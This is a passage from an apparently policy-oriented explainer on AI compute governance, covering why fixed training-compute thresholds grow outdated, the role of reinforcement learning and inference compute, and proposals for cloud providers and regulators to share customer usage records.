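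Measures to make AI on private machines safer have to be taken outside the cloud. A developer can test a model before releasing it and withhold the weights if the results are bad. Software companies can get security fixes to users faster, which would have shortened the period in which the Firefox attacks worked. Governments could in principle require controls in chips, but the new chips would take years to replace the ones people already own.

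### When training is no longer one large run

Compute thresholds date from a period when developers did most of a model's training in one long run that taught it to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so much of the work can look to a compute provider like an ordinary chatbot answering questions. It can also run on servers without fast connections between them. The European Commission's guidelines count computing used to generate training data towards a model's training total, so they probably include these attempts. But usually only the developer can say which answers went into training and which went to customers.

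The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's computing. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to serving users, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments.

Inference can also make a finished model more capable, because a model often does better if it reasons for longer before answering or if many copies work on a task together. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A training threshold misses customers who only run agents, but a limit on capacity, like the one in the November export rule, can cover them.

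### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Suppose a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack takes 10²⁶ operations to train, a government sets its threshold at that figure, and the computing needed halves every year. The last column shows how long Corvane's 20,000 chips would take to train such a model.

| Years after the rule | Operations needed | Threshold compared with need | Training time for Corvane |
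|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Equal | 145 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Twice as high | 72 days |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Four times as high | 36 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | Eight times as high | 18 days |

After one year, Corvane could train the model with half the computing that would trigger a check. After three years, the threshold would be eight times too high. The computing needed may halve faster than once a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the threshold would be about 23 times too high after three years.

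The dollar cost falls even faster, because chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises by about 30% a year over the long term, although strong demand pushed rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026. If the first model in the example cost $100 million to train, a model with the same ability would cost about $5.7 million three years later. A medium-sized business or a well-funded criminal group could then afford to train a model that only a few large companies could have afforded before.

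The government could divide the threshold by eight to keep up, but that would bring in many more customers. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. After three years at that rate, one quarter's new chips could complete about 16 times as many runs of the original size as a quarter's chips can today, or about 125 times as many runs one-eighth that size. Checks that had covered a few dozen famous developers would then extend to ordinary companies.

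The regular reviews that Egan and Heim want would let a government choose between these two errors, but would not remove either. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay accurate for longer, but a compute provider could not apply it, so the developer would have to test the model or let a regulator test it.

An outdated threshold can be acceptable if defences have improved, for instance if browsers have by then fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit. It is much less acceptable when a model could help with biological weapons, because hospitals and vaccine makers cannot adapt as quickly as software companies.

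### Adding up the records

Most of the proposed remedies require companies or governments to share information that they now rarely share.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Providers report computing use in a standard form, and a regulator adds it up (Heim and colleagues) | Proposal |
| Providers tell one another about customers who split their work, with guidance on antitrust law (Egan and Heim) | Proposal |
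| An international body sets standards for customer checks and names countries that fall short (Egan and Heim) | Proposal |
| The United States restricts large rentals abroad to companies from arms-embargoed countries | In force, without an international agreement |
| Developers notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ operations | In force, using developers' own figures |
| Leading developers share information about threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | In operation, but voluntary |

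The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, comes closest to shared reporting between companies. Its information-sharing agreement covers dangerous capabilities and attacks on models, but it does not give a regulator a list of how many chips each customer rents.

Banking law has a closer precedent. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from liability when they share information about customers they suspect of money laundering, as long as they follow certain rules. Congress could give compute providers similar protection.

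Countries can cooperate without a treaty, as they do through the Financial Action Task Force. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members inspect one another's systems, and foreign banks can become reluctant to deal with a country on its public lists. China is a member. An equivalent body for computing could start with very few countries, since the United States and China together have received over 80% of recent AI capacity, but their governments are also the least likely to show each other cloud customers' records.

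Under agreements based on the CLOUD Act, British and Australian authorities can already ask American providers directly for data in serious criminal cases. These requests concern particular suspects, so they could help trace the fraud gang after a victim complained, but would not reveal that an unknown company had rented chips in three countries.

Heim and colleagues expect foreign governments and customers to worry about what an American scheme would disclose, and suggest that industry privacy standards could help. A standard report might contain only a company's verified name, its ultimate owner and how much computing it used that month. A regulator could add up the usage in these reports without telling Amazon which customers also rent from Microsoft.
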